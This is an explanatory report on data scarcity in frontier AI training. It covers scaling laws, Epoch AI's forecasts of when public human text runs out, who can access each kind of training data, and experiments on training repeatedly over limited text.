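# Data scarcity as a limit on frontier AI, and who controls the remaining supply

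## What training data is and three ways it can run short

Training data is the text, computer code, images and recordings from which an artificial intelligence model learns. Language models, which power ChatGPT and similar assistants, need more of it with each generation. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from about 3 billion tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) of Wikipedia and books. GPT-2, which OpenAI released a year later, used about 10 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, according to Held's lecture slides, *Data, Data, and Data*. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion text tokens for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That is at least a thousand times as much as GPT-2 used seven years earlier, and the amount people write has not grown a thousandfold in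 that time.

Forecasters have warned since 2022 that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, could use up public human-written text within years. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens. Whether running out would matter depends on what the text does for a model.

### How a model learns from text

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI count one token as about 0.8 of an English word on average, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, or roughly eight million long novels.

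The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each one, the training program compares it with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output. Because the text itself contains the correct answers, any written sentence can be used for training, which is why developers collected so many ordinary web pages.

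Engineers track progress with the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one in twenty gives about 3.0. The loss that matters is the validation loss, measured on text that the developer held back from training.

Raw web pages make poor training data. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual cleaning: developers strip out menus and boilerplate, favour sources such as Wikipedia and books, and delete duplicates so that the model does not memorise repeated passages. Automatic filters then remove hate speech and other unwanted material, but some also remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. The amount of text available for training therefore depends partly on how strict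 developers choose to be.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question or doing a job. Developers train it to do those things in post-training, the later stages that use demonstrations, ratings or graded tasks. Demonstrations are worked examples of a good response. Some come from people and some from other models. OpenThoughts, for example, is a public collection of step-by-step reasoning generated by more advanced models. For ratings, people (or, increasingly, a stronger model) compare two answers and pick the better one. Graded tasks suit subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming. The model makes many attempts, an automatic checker scores each one right or wrong, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones.

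Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but the text is much harder to get. Developers have little use for a forum post about tax, for example, and want an accountant's full working or a problem whose answer can be reliably checked.

### Why more computation calls for more text

The argument that text could become the limiting input comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computation. Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6 × N × D. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more.

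In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. For ten times the computation, the team recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The field largely followed this advice. By early 2022 most of the largest models, some with more than 500 billion parameters, had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

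Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice by training more than 400 models at the Google laboratory DeepMind. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine computation budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest used up the budget before processing enough text, so error was lowest at a size in between. As the budget rose, the best model size and amount of text grew in nearly equal proportion. The other two methods gave similar answers. Researchers call training at this balance compute-optimal, and the resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

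The formula they fitted has three parts:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E, about 1.69, is the error that would remain however large the model and however much text it was trained on, because language is never fully predictable. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about five equally likely tokens. The second part is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. The fitted constants are A ≈ 406, B ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

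Two DeepMind models trained with nearly the same computation show the trade-off between the size penalty and the text penalty. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a text penalty of about 0.25. DeepMind then built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, about 0.08, but its text penalty is only about 0.16, so the total is lower. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on such tests than on text-prediction scores, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the passages used to measure text prediction in its training data. They also acknowledged that this was their only pair of comparable runs at large scale.

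If D is 20 times N, computation equals 120 × N², so the ideal model size and amount of text both grow with the square root of computation. A hundred times more computation therefore requires ten times more text. Under the 2020 advice, that increase would have required only about 3.5 times more, and text would have seemed much less likely to run out. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

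In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 results allow three readings of the test models' sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under each reading and got a ratio of about 20 every time. Only fairly large errors of particular kinds, such as a systematic overstatement of the smaller models' sizes, would have made the ratio change as budgets grow. Because they reused the original runs, their check strengthens the 2022 analysis but doesn't extend it to today's much larger models.

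Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which can be very large for a popular product. To reduce that cost, developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal for the computation spent. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. This commercial pressure makes text run short sooner than the scaling laws alone would suggest.

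The classical laws also assume that a developer can always find new text. If D cannot grow, the third term of the formula stays fixed, and making the model larger removes less and less of the remaining error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes three situations. Training is compute-bound when computation is the limit, data-bound when a fixed text collection is, and model-bound when the model's own size is. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) quantifies the data-bound case as the ratio of the text available to the text that compute-optimal training would require. If the next generation of models uses a hundred times more computation and so needs ten times more text, the ratio falls to around 10%. That figure assumes that current models already use nearly all public text, which is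 itself a forecast.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

In the scaling laws, D is the number of training tokens, whatever they contain. A trillion tokens of repair manuals and a trillion tokens of celebrity gossip have the same D, although they would produce very different models. The scaling laws therefore describe only one way data can run short, which is having too few tokens.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects data shortages to slow AI-driven AI research but not stop it. Its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways training data can run short, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

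A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more data of the kind it already has. For example, it may have trained on all of Wikipedia and would benefit from a second Wikipedia of equal quality. A shortage of quality means the data shows the skill, but not done well enough. A model may have trained on thousands of muddled attempts at hard mathematics problems and very few complete expert solutions. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing from the data. The web has plenty of finished financial models in Excel, for example, but hardly any step-by-step records of analysts building them.

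These shortages need different remedies. A developer who lacks quantity can train on the same text again or have a model rewrite it in new forms. Better filters raise average quality, and so do expert solutions if the developer can pay for them. Filters and expert solutions do little for coverage, which requires someone to record the work as it happens or obtain records from whoever already keeps them. Validation loss is also a poor way to detect gaps in coverage, because the held-back text normally comes from the same collection as the training text and so lacks the same skills.

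The three kinds of shortage can overlap. For example, a gap in coverage becomes a shortage of quantity once a developer has recorded a hundred analysts at work. The harm from a coverage gap also depends on how well models carry skills over from one task to another, and Forethought thinks that what they learn from graded tasks still transfers fairly poorly. It also judges that limits on quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that newer techniques, especially reinforcement learning, kept overall progress going in 2025. The essay gives no measurements to support this judgement, so it needs testing against training experiments and released models.

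### Who can get each kind of data

Developers already draw on much more than the public web. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists public web text, material from partners, conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (subject to users' settings and opt-outs), text generated by its own earlier models, and tasks that experienced professionals wrote to represent office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus "acquired physical texts". The summaries are good evidence that developers use a kind of data, but poor evidence of how much of it they use. In its audit *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded most of the summaries C for transparency and found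 only one from a Chinese developer.

The main kinds of supply differ a good deal in who can reach them.

| Kind of supply | What it contains | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Articles, forums, reference pages, open-source code | Anyone who runs a crawler or downloads Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, though some sites refuse crawlers |
| Books | Printed and digital works | Anyone who can buy copies or a licence, within the limits of copyright |
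| Model-written text | Rewritten documents, worked solutions, practice questions | Most easily, developers with strong models of their own |
| Made-to-order tasks | Expert demonstrations, graded problems, simulated workplaces | Anyone who can pay the experts and suppliers |
| Interaction logs | Chats, clicks, edits, accepted suggestions | The company that runs the product, within its privacy terms |
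| Health and telecom records | Diagnoses, prescriptions, call and location histories | Hospitals, insurers, health services and phone operators; outsiders need their agreement and a legal basis |

Not everyone has access to the best model-written text, even though the supply appears unlimited. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic document saying that using Claude to develop a competing model breaks the company's terms of service. In the same document, Anthropic describes new safeguards that make Claude less effective on requests to build frontier language models. A developer without a strong model of its own can instead generate text with a model whose parameters are free to download, if that model's licence allows it.

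Private records are hard to obtain for legal and commercial reasons. Villalobos and colleagues left instant messages out of their estimate of the usable stock because of legal problems and because the messages are scattered across competing companies' platforms. Forethought adds that a company may withhold data that sets it apart, since an AI developer that trained on it could sell the resulting skill to the company's competitors. According to Forethought, AI developers currently win business clients by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects companies to become less reluctant as their data becomes more valuable, either because developers offer enough money or because they agree to build a model that only the data's owner may use. Owners could still hold out for a better price or prefer to keep running their own business.

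This leaves two questions, and the evidence for one does not settle the other. Does a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage limit what frontier models can do, or do developers keep finding substitutes? And does control over the remaining data give its holders lasting power over rivals, or give governments a practical way to influence how AI develops?

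## Forecasts of when public human text runs out

The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, which published one in 2022, a revision in 2024 and a broader outlook in 2025. All three compare the amount of usable public text with the size of the largest training datasets to estimate when the datasets will catch up. The 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues has the most detailed method.

### Counting the text

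Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index, the pages its search engine can find. They chose 100 words, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web documents, and checked how many pages Google reports containing it. If a word appears in one document in a thousand and Google reports 300 million results, the index should hold about 300 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At the average page length, the median is equivalent to roughly 510 trillion tokens.

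The estimate of how much text the web holds is rough. Using Google's ordinary search page instead of its programming interface would roughly halve it, because the page reports about half as many results. The method also assumes that its sample, from Common Crawl, has the same mix of languages as the web. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one group that studies languages online puts the web's share near 20%. If that group is right, the web holds about 2.25 times as much text as estimated.

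Villalobos and colleagues also sized up the sources that they left out of the forecast.

| Source | Raw size, in trillions of tokens | In the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | About 130 | Yes, as part of the indexed web |
| Indexed web | About 510 | Yes |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram | About 760 | No |
| Instant messages | More than 1,000 | No |
| Images, converted to an equivalent amount of text | A few hundred | No |
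| Video, converted in the same way | About 1,000 | No |

The estimate for closed platforms is accurate only to within a factor of ten. The researchers estimated how much text four sites hold and divided each result by the site's share of web traffic, which gave totals for the web from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens. Even so, because demand grows so fast, they calculate that using the closed platforms would delay a shortage by only a couple of years, and using instant messages by less than one.

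### From raw text to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the indexed web without making their models noticeably worse. Because developers can train on the same text more than once, they then adjust this upward by two to five times, a range based on 2023 experiments.

Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition brings the total to about 300 trillion. Epoch AI calls this the effective stock and gives a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A model that used up the stock would have trained on about 100 trillion different tokens of good text, roughly three times each.

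The estimate also assumes that the text is available to any developer. One who relied on Common Crawl alone would have much less, because it has only about a quarter as much text as Google's index. In the 2022 version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely collect 100 trillion words of unfiltered text, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record text messages, phone calls and video meetings, which they considered far outside what the public would accept.

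### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by combining two models. One extends the past growth of training datasets, and the other uses the expected growth in computation to estimate how much text a compute-optimal model would need. That amount grows with the square root of computation, so if computation quadruples each year, the text needed doubles. In the combined projection, datasets most likely reach the effective stock around 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032.

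The first model is easy to check by hand. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. If datasets grow 2.7 times a year from that size, they reach 42 trillion tokens after one year, 114 trillion after two and 307 trillion after three, passing 300 trillion in mid-2027.

The forecast date depends on both the stock of text and how fast training datasets grow. Epoch AI has published growth rates of 2.4 times a year in the 2024 paper, 2.7 in its 2025 report and 3.7 in its online table of language models. The table in this section repeats the calculation from the same starting point with different assumptions.

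| Effective stock | Datasets double yearly | Grow 2.7 times yearly | Grow 3.7 times yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Early 2027 | Spring 2026 | Late 2025 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2027 |

If training datasets grow 2.7 times a year, a tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date by only a little over two years. Epoch AI can therefore give a fairly narrow range of dates despite being very unsure how much text exists. The weaker assumption is that growth stays steady. Most of the 2025 models in Epoch AI's table trained on less than the 42 trillion tokens that steady growth implies for mid-2025, although the leading laboratories disclose little about their largest datasets.

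A second calculation gives the amount of computation at which a compute-optimal model would need the whole stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens calls for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token:

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they calculate it for the point where their two projected lines cross in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens rather than 300 trillion. Computation rises with the square of the amount of text, so a third more text takes nearly 80% more computation. Either figure is hundreds of times the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Llama 3.1 405B used.

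### Smaller and larger models than the rule suggests

These calculations assume that developers use 20 tokens per parameter, but many overtrain by using more. If a developer uses five times as many tokens per parameter, the same amount of training compute requires about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of five). Using 100 times as many tokens per parameter requires ten times as much text.

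Villalobos and colleagues built a simple economic model of a developer to see how far overtraining might go. The developer divides a fixed amount of computation between training an AI model and answering customers' requests. Customers buy more when the AI model is better and less when the price is higher. The developer picks the model size, amount of text and price that maximize its profit.

The results depend heavily on how customers behave. When demand responds only weakly to price, the best policy stays close to 20 tokens per parameter. With more price-sensitive customers, the best ratio is about five times that, and it can reach 100 times if demand also responds strongly to quality. The text runs out in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. The researchers tried a range of plausible values for customer behaviour instead of measuring it, and the 2025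 date, which rests on an extreme assumption, was not their main forecast. For comparison, they estimate that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained at about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

A developer who is short of text can also undertrain, which means training a larger model on the same text. Under the loss formula, the gains fade quickly. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, limited text adds about 0.036 to the loss and limited model size adds about 0.013. Making the model 100 times larger cuts the size term to about 0.003, but the text term stays at 0.036.

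Using a later refit of the formula, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could improve models as much as up to 100 times more computation would if text were unlimited, but that it would require 100 to 1,000 times more computation to do so. They expect this to let progress continue at a slowing rate for another three to six years and then plateau.

The estimate leaves out a commercial problem with undertraining. The cost of running a model rises with its size, and these models would have hundreds or thousands of trillions of parameters, so they would be hard to sell to customers who want cheap answers.

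### How the forecasts have held up

Epoch AI's first forecast has already missed its main date. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that datasets would exhaust high-quality text in 2024, with 90% intervals running from 2023 to late 2025, and that lower-quality text would last until the 2030s or 2040s. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, also cited the 2024 date, and *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* (Palazzolo) reported that forecast as a shortage likely "sometime this year".

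The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was based on three well-known training collections then in use, in which books, scientific papers and computer code made up between 30% and 50% of the total. The researchers estimated how many books, papers and code files existed, then scaled up to a full collection in the same proportions. This gave about nine trillion words, or a little over ten trillion tokens.

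The forecast's projection of demand was close. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, so datasets did pass the estimated stock at about the predicted time. The estimate of supply was too low, because developers had found much more usable text than the forecast allowed for.

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the revision to two findings from 2023. A team led by Guilherme Penedo found that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because web pages are far more plentiful, this raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. A team led by Niklas Muennighoff found that models can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together with the change of method, these findings raised the estimate from about 10 trillion tokens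 to 300 trillion and moved the expected date from 2024 to about 2028.

A thirtyfold increase in supply therefore added about four years. Another improvement of the same size would add about three and a half years at growth of 2.7 times a year, but it is far from certain that one is available. Developers can gain only once from learning to filter the web well, and models learn less from each extra pass over the same text.

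Still, the revision is a reason to treat the stock as dependent on technique. The researchers knew this in 2022, when they listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources among the things that could upset their forecast. The 2024 forecast can't be judged yet. Its range opened in 2026 and runs to 2032, so even a shortage five years from now would be consistent with it.

### Text may run out while data does not

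Epoch AI was more optimistic about data as a whole in *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI accepts that training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain, and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP. A compute-optimal model of that size would need almost 580 trillion tokens, nearly twice the effective stock. Epoch AI expects images, video and synthetic data to make up the difference.

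How much images and video add to the public stock of data depends on how many tokens an image is worth. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues cited one study that put the information in an image at three tokens or more, while the software that feeds images into models often uses hundreds. They used an intermediate value of 30 and concluded that images and video would not change their forecast much. In 2025 Epoch AI based its estimate on how existing models split images and video into tokens, and concluded that these sources might multiply the public stock by ten or more.

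Neither conversion measures what a language model learns from a picture. Epoch AI acknowledges that, for such a conversion to hold, images and video would have to improve valuable skills as much as text does, and that models were still weaker on visual questions than on written ones. If most of the useful content of a video is in what people say, the 2024 paper greatly overstates how much video adds, because it counts each second as 30 tokens and people speak at no more than four or five tokens a second.

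The usefulness of synthetic data is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. That is an eighth of the effective stock, and usage has grown since. But the volume of generated text matters less than whether developers can turn it into good training data, which is easiest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its reasoning model R1, and that the model produced trillions of tokens in working on them.

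Training of this kind needs relatively little human text but a great deal of computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point about simulations and reinforcement learning, which developers can expand by adding computation. It still puts the "data wall" first among the possible obstacles to AI progress. If these substitutes work well, developers could mostly make up for a shortage of text by buying more chips. Epoch AI is unsure how widely they will work, because answers in many fields may be hard to check and important skills may be beyond what models can already generate.

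The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review set up by governments, reaches a similar conclusion about the period to 2030. It cites forecasts that the computation behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. It describes the availability of training data after 2030 as unclear. But it puts the supply of high-quality public text at only about ten trillion tokens and describes models as already "approaching this limit". That figure matches Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, and Llama 3 was trained on more text than that two years before the review appeared. The review's general conclusion therefore deserves more weight than this figure.

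Some prominent people in the industry think the limit has already arrived. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has claimed that developers have exhausted all human data for AI training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both remarks and rejects them, but OpenMined has a stake in the argument because it develops technology for using private data without exposing it. Sutskever's and Musk's experience running companies that train large models gives their views some weight. However, neither published an estimate that others could check, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a forecast with stated assumptions.

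Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its data forecast in 2026. Its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, published no posts about the supply of text from late May to late August, though it did publish one on a possible shortage of computation and another on whether financing will limit computation.

### What a date cannot show

These forecasts give the year in which text would run out if present trends continue. If that year passes without a shortage, there may be more text than expected, or developers may have needed less of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a lack of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computation into performance. OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. A slowdown for those reasons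 makes the text last longer, but it is not evidence of how much text there is.

A developer that had trained on all public text could still build better models by undertraining, improving its methods or using other data. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024, but they thought there was only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. That figure came from a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

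In 2024 the researchers again expected developers to get past the shortage, partly because laboratories were spending far less on data than on computation and could afford to spend more. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, was more cautious in Fortune (2024), comparing the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" and saying that AI might struggle to keep up its pace once the reserves were gone. These views are compatible, because the forecast shows that one cheap and plentiful input is finite but does not test the researchers' judgement that developers can replace it.

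The totals also count every token equally, so they can't show gaps in coverage. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked answers to become more valuable, along with data on subjects that models know poorly, such as programming languages with little public code, though it acknowledges there is little evidence on this yet.

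## Experiments that train on the same text many times

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumes that developers make about three passes over the usable web. Extra passes require only more computation, which developers can still buy. How long public text lasts therefore depends partly on how many times models can usefully train on it.

### The 2023 experiments

Before 2023, most developers trained their large language models on each document only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repeating the same text. They trained more than 400 models on web text, ranging from 10 million to nearly 9 billion parameters, and trained some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data.

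One set of runs kept the model size and computation fixed and varied only how much of the text was new. The largest model processed 178 billion tokens in each run. Training it on 44 billion different tokens four times gave a validation loss only 0.5% higher than training it on 178 billion different tokens once.

They summarised the results in a formula for effective tokens, meaning the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

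effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

A fitted formula for the equivalent amount of unique text is U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are therefore equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. The limit is about 16 times, however many passes a developer makes.

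This formula implies that extra passes can become useless but never harmful, which later experiments contradicted. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and its validation loss began to rise after enough passes. This is overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text that do not help it predict new text. The 2023 team had also noticed overfitting, but left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting the formula.

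### How many passes are too many

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the scaling law. The simplest version of their formula is:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U × passes)ᵝ + P × (passes − 1) × N/U

The first three parts are the ordinary law, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The fourth is a penalty that grows with every extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. Repetition still helps because of the third part, but beyond some point the penalty outweighs the gain.

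The researchers then trained the models that different laws gave as best for the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ordinary law gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and a fuller version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The last model did best. Its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 19.3 for the 2023 law's model and 20.4 for the ordinary law's.

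Studies have given different advice on how many passes to make over the same text, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, traced much of the disagreement to what each study held fixed. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near four at every size. The penalty for repetition depends mainly on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter.

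They also found that a second pass over the same text was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as new text. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes. This supports the forecast's assumption of three passes in its estimate of 300 trillion tokens, provided the pattern holds for models about 40,000 times larger than those tested.

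The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. After 16 passes, a small model trained on computer code performed clearly worse than it had at its best, while one trained on books did not. Code is more repetitive than books, so a model needs fewer passes to learn what it can from code.

### Getting more out of each pass

The harm from overfitting depends on the training method, and the most effective remedy so far is stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero after each training update. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the relevant parameters back up, but the quirks of a single document rarely do. This leaves the model less capacity for memorising.

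Developers usually set weight decay at 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Strong weight decay and a retuned number of passes reversed that result, and ordinary training would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the larger model.

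They improved on this with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text whose predictions are averaged. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what ordinary training would achieve with 3.75 times the text. The researchers also report 5.17 times, but that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

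In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues built on this work with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The table gives validation losses for three of the models trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 |
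| Many passes, ordinary weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Many passes, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| The same, with masking | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

The middle model's loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 when the team switched from ordinary to strong weight decay, so the model typically gave the correct next token more than one and a half times as much probability. Weight decay doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the team also raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and changed the number of passes. Lovelace and colleagues changed only weight decay, and found that a strong setting cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

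Masking hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, up to half of them, and trains the model to predict the next token from both the complete and the masked version. A model can't easily recite a memorised passage when parts of it are missing. The gain was about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking has the same effect as training on 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text, though this figure too is for models of infinite size.

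The benefit on practical tests is harder to judge. Masking raised the largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

Larger compute budgets need different training settings. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained on 100 million tokens with an earlier recipe. Loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose with more computation. When they adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to each model size and number of passes, and used ensembles, loss fell to 3.27 at the same budget. Ten times the computation lowered it only slightly further, to just under 3.20.

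Another approach is to keep some of the parameters at zero during training and regularly change which ones. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, did this in 500 runs with up to 2.6 billion unique tokens and 16 passes. Keeping half the parameters at zero raised the constant R* in the 2023 formula for effective tokens from 4.4 to 6.9. Repetition could then make a collection as useful as one at most 7.9 times its size, instead of 5.4. Computation savings were greatest with about 60% to 75% of the parameters at zero. The researchers estimate that such models match the best ordinary ones with an eighth to a tenth of the computation, but existing software often can't skip the zeros efficiently enough to achieve the full saving.

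The constant for ordinary models was 4.4 in this study and about 15 in the 2023 one, although both used the same formula and text from the same web collection, so the limit on repetition evidently depends on more than the text.

### Why a shortage of text hurts larger models more

In the 2022 scaling law, often called the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited text does not depend on model size. Cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens should therefore raise the loss by the same amount in every model, but Xu and colleagues found that the increase grew with model size. A small model can't learn everything in 100 million tokens, so more text helps it little, while a large model has spare capacity and is limited mainly by the amount of text.

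Their alternative, called SoftQ, joins the size and text penalties:

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

SoftQ puts the size and text terms inside one bracket and raises the whole bracket to a power. While the size term is large, changes in the text term have little effect. As the model grows, the size term shrinks and the text term dominates. Both formulas have five fitted constants, but after fitting on 100, 200 and 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

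Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identifies other faults in the older formula. It cannot represent overfitting, and it treats new and repeated tokens the same. Its predicted loss also rises without limit as text runs short, whereas a real model can limit its loss by guessing.

### Different words, same meaning

Developers' filters for duplicate documents mostly compare wording, so two articles that explain photosynthesis in different words both stay in the training data. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such pairs act more and more like exact copies as models become more capable.

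Researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and altered them, for example by translating them into Chinese, French and German. They then calculated how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes depended largely on surface features such as the language. In stronger models, a page and its translation changed the parameters in similar ways, so the second version taught the model less that was new.

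Large collections also contain more of these near-repeats than smaller samples suggest. The researchers converted 192 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. As the sample grew to about a million pages, the distances shrank at a steady rate. Beyond ten million, they shrank much faster, even though the publishers of the collection had already removed duplicates.

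In the researchers' theory, a collection with K distinct meanings is equivalent to at most K/ρ independent documents, where ρ is the share of the training signal that comes from meaning instead of wording. A collection with a billion meanings could supply up to ten billion useful documents to a weak model with ρ at 0.1, but only up to 1.25 billion to a strong model with ρ at 0.8. Epoch AI's forecast uses the same stock figure for every model, so under this theory the forecast overstates what the most capable models can still learn from public text.

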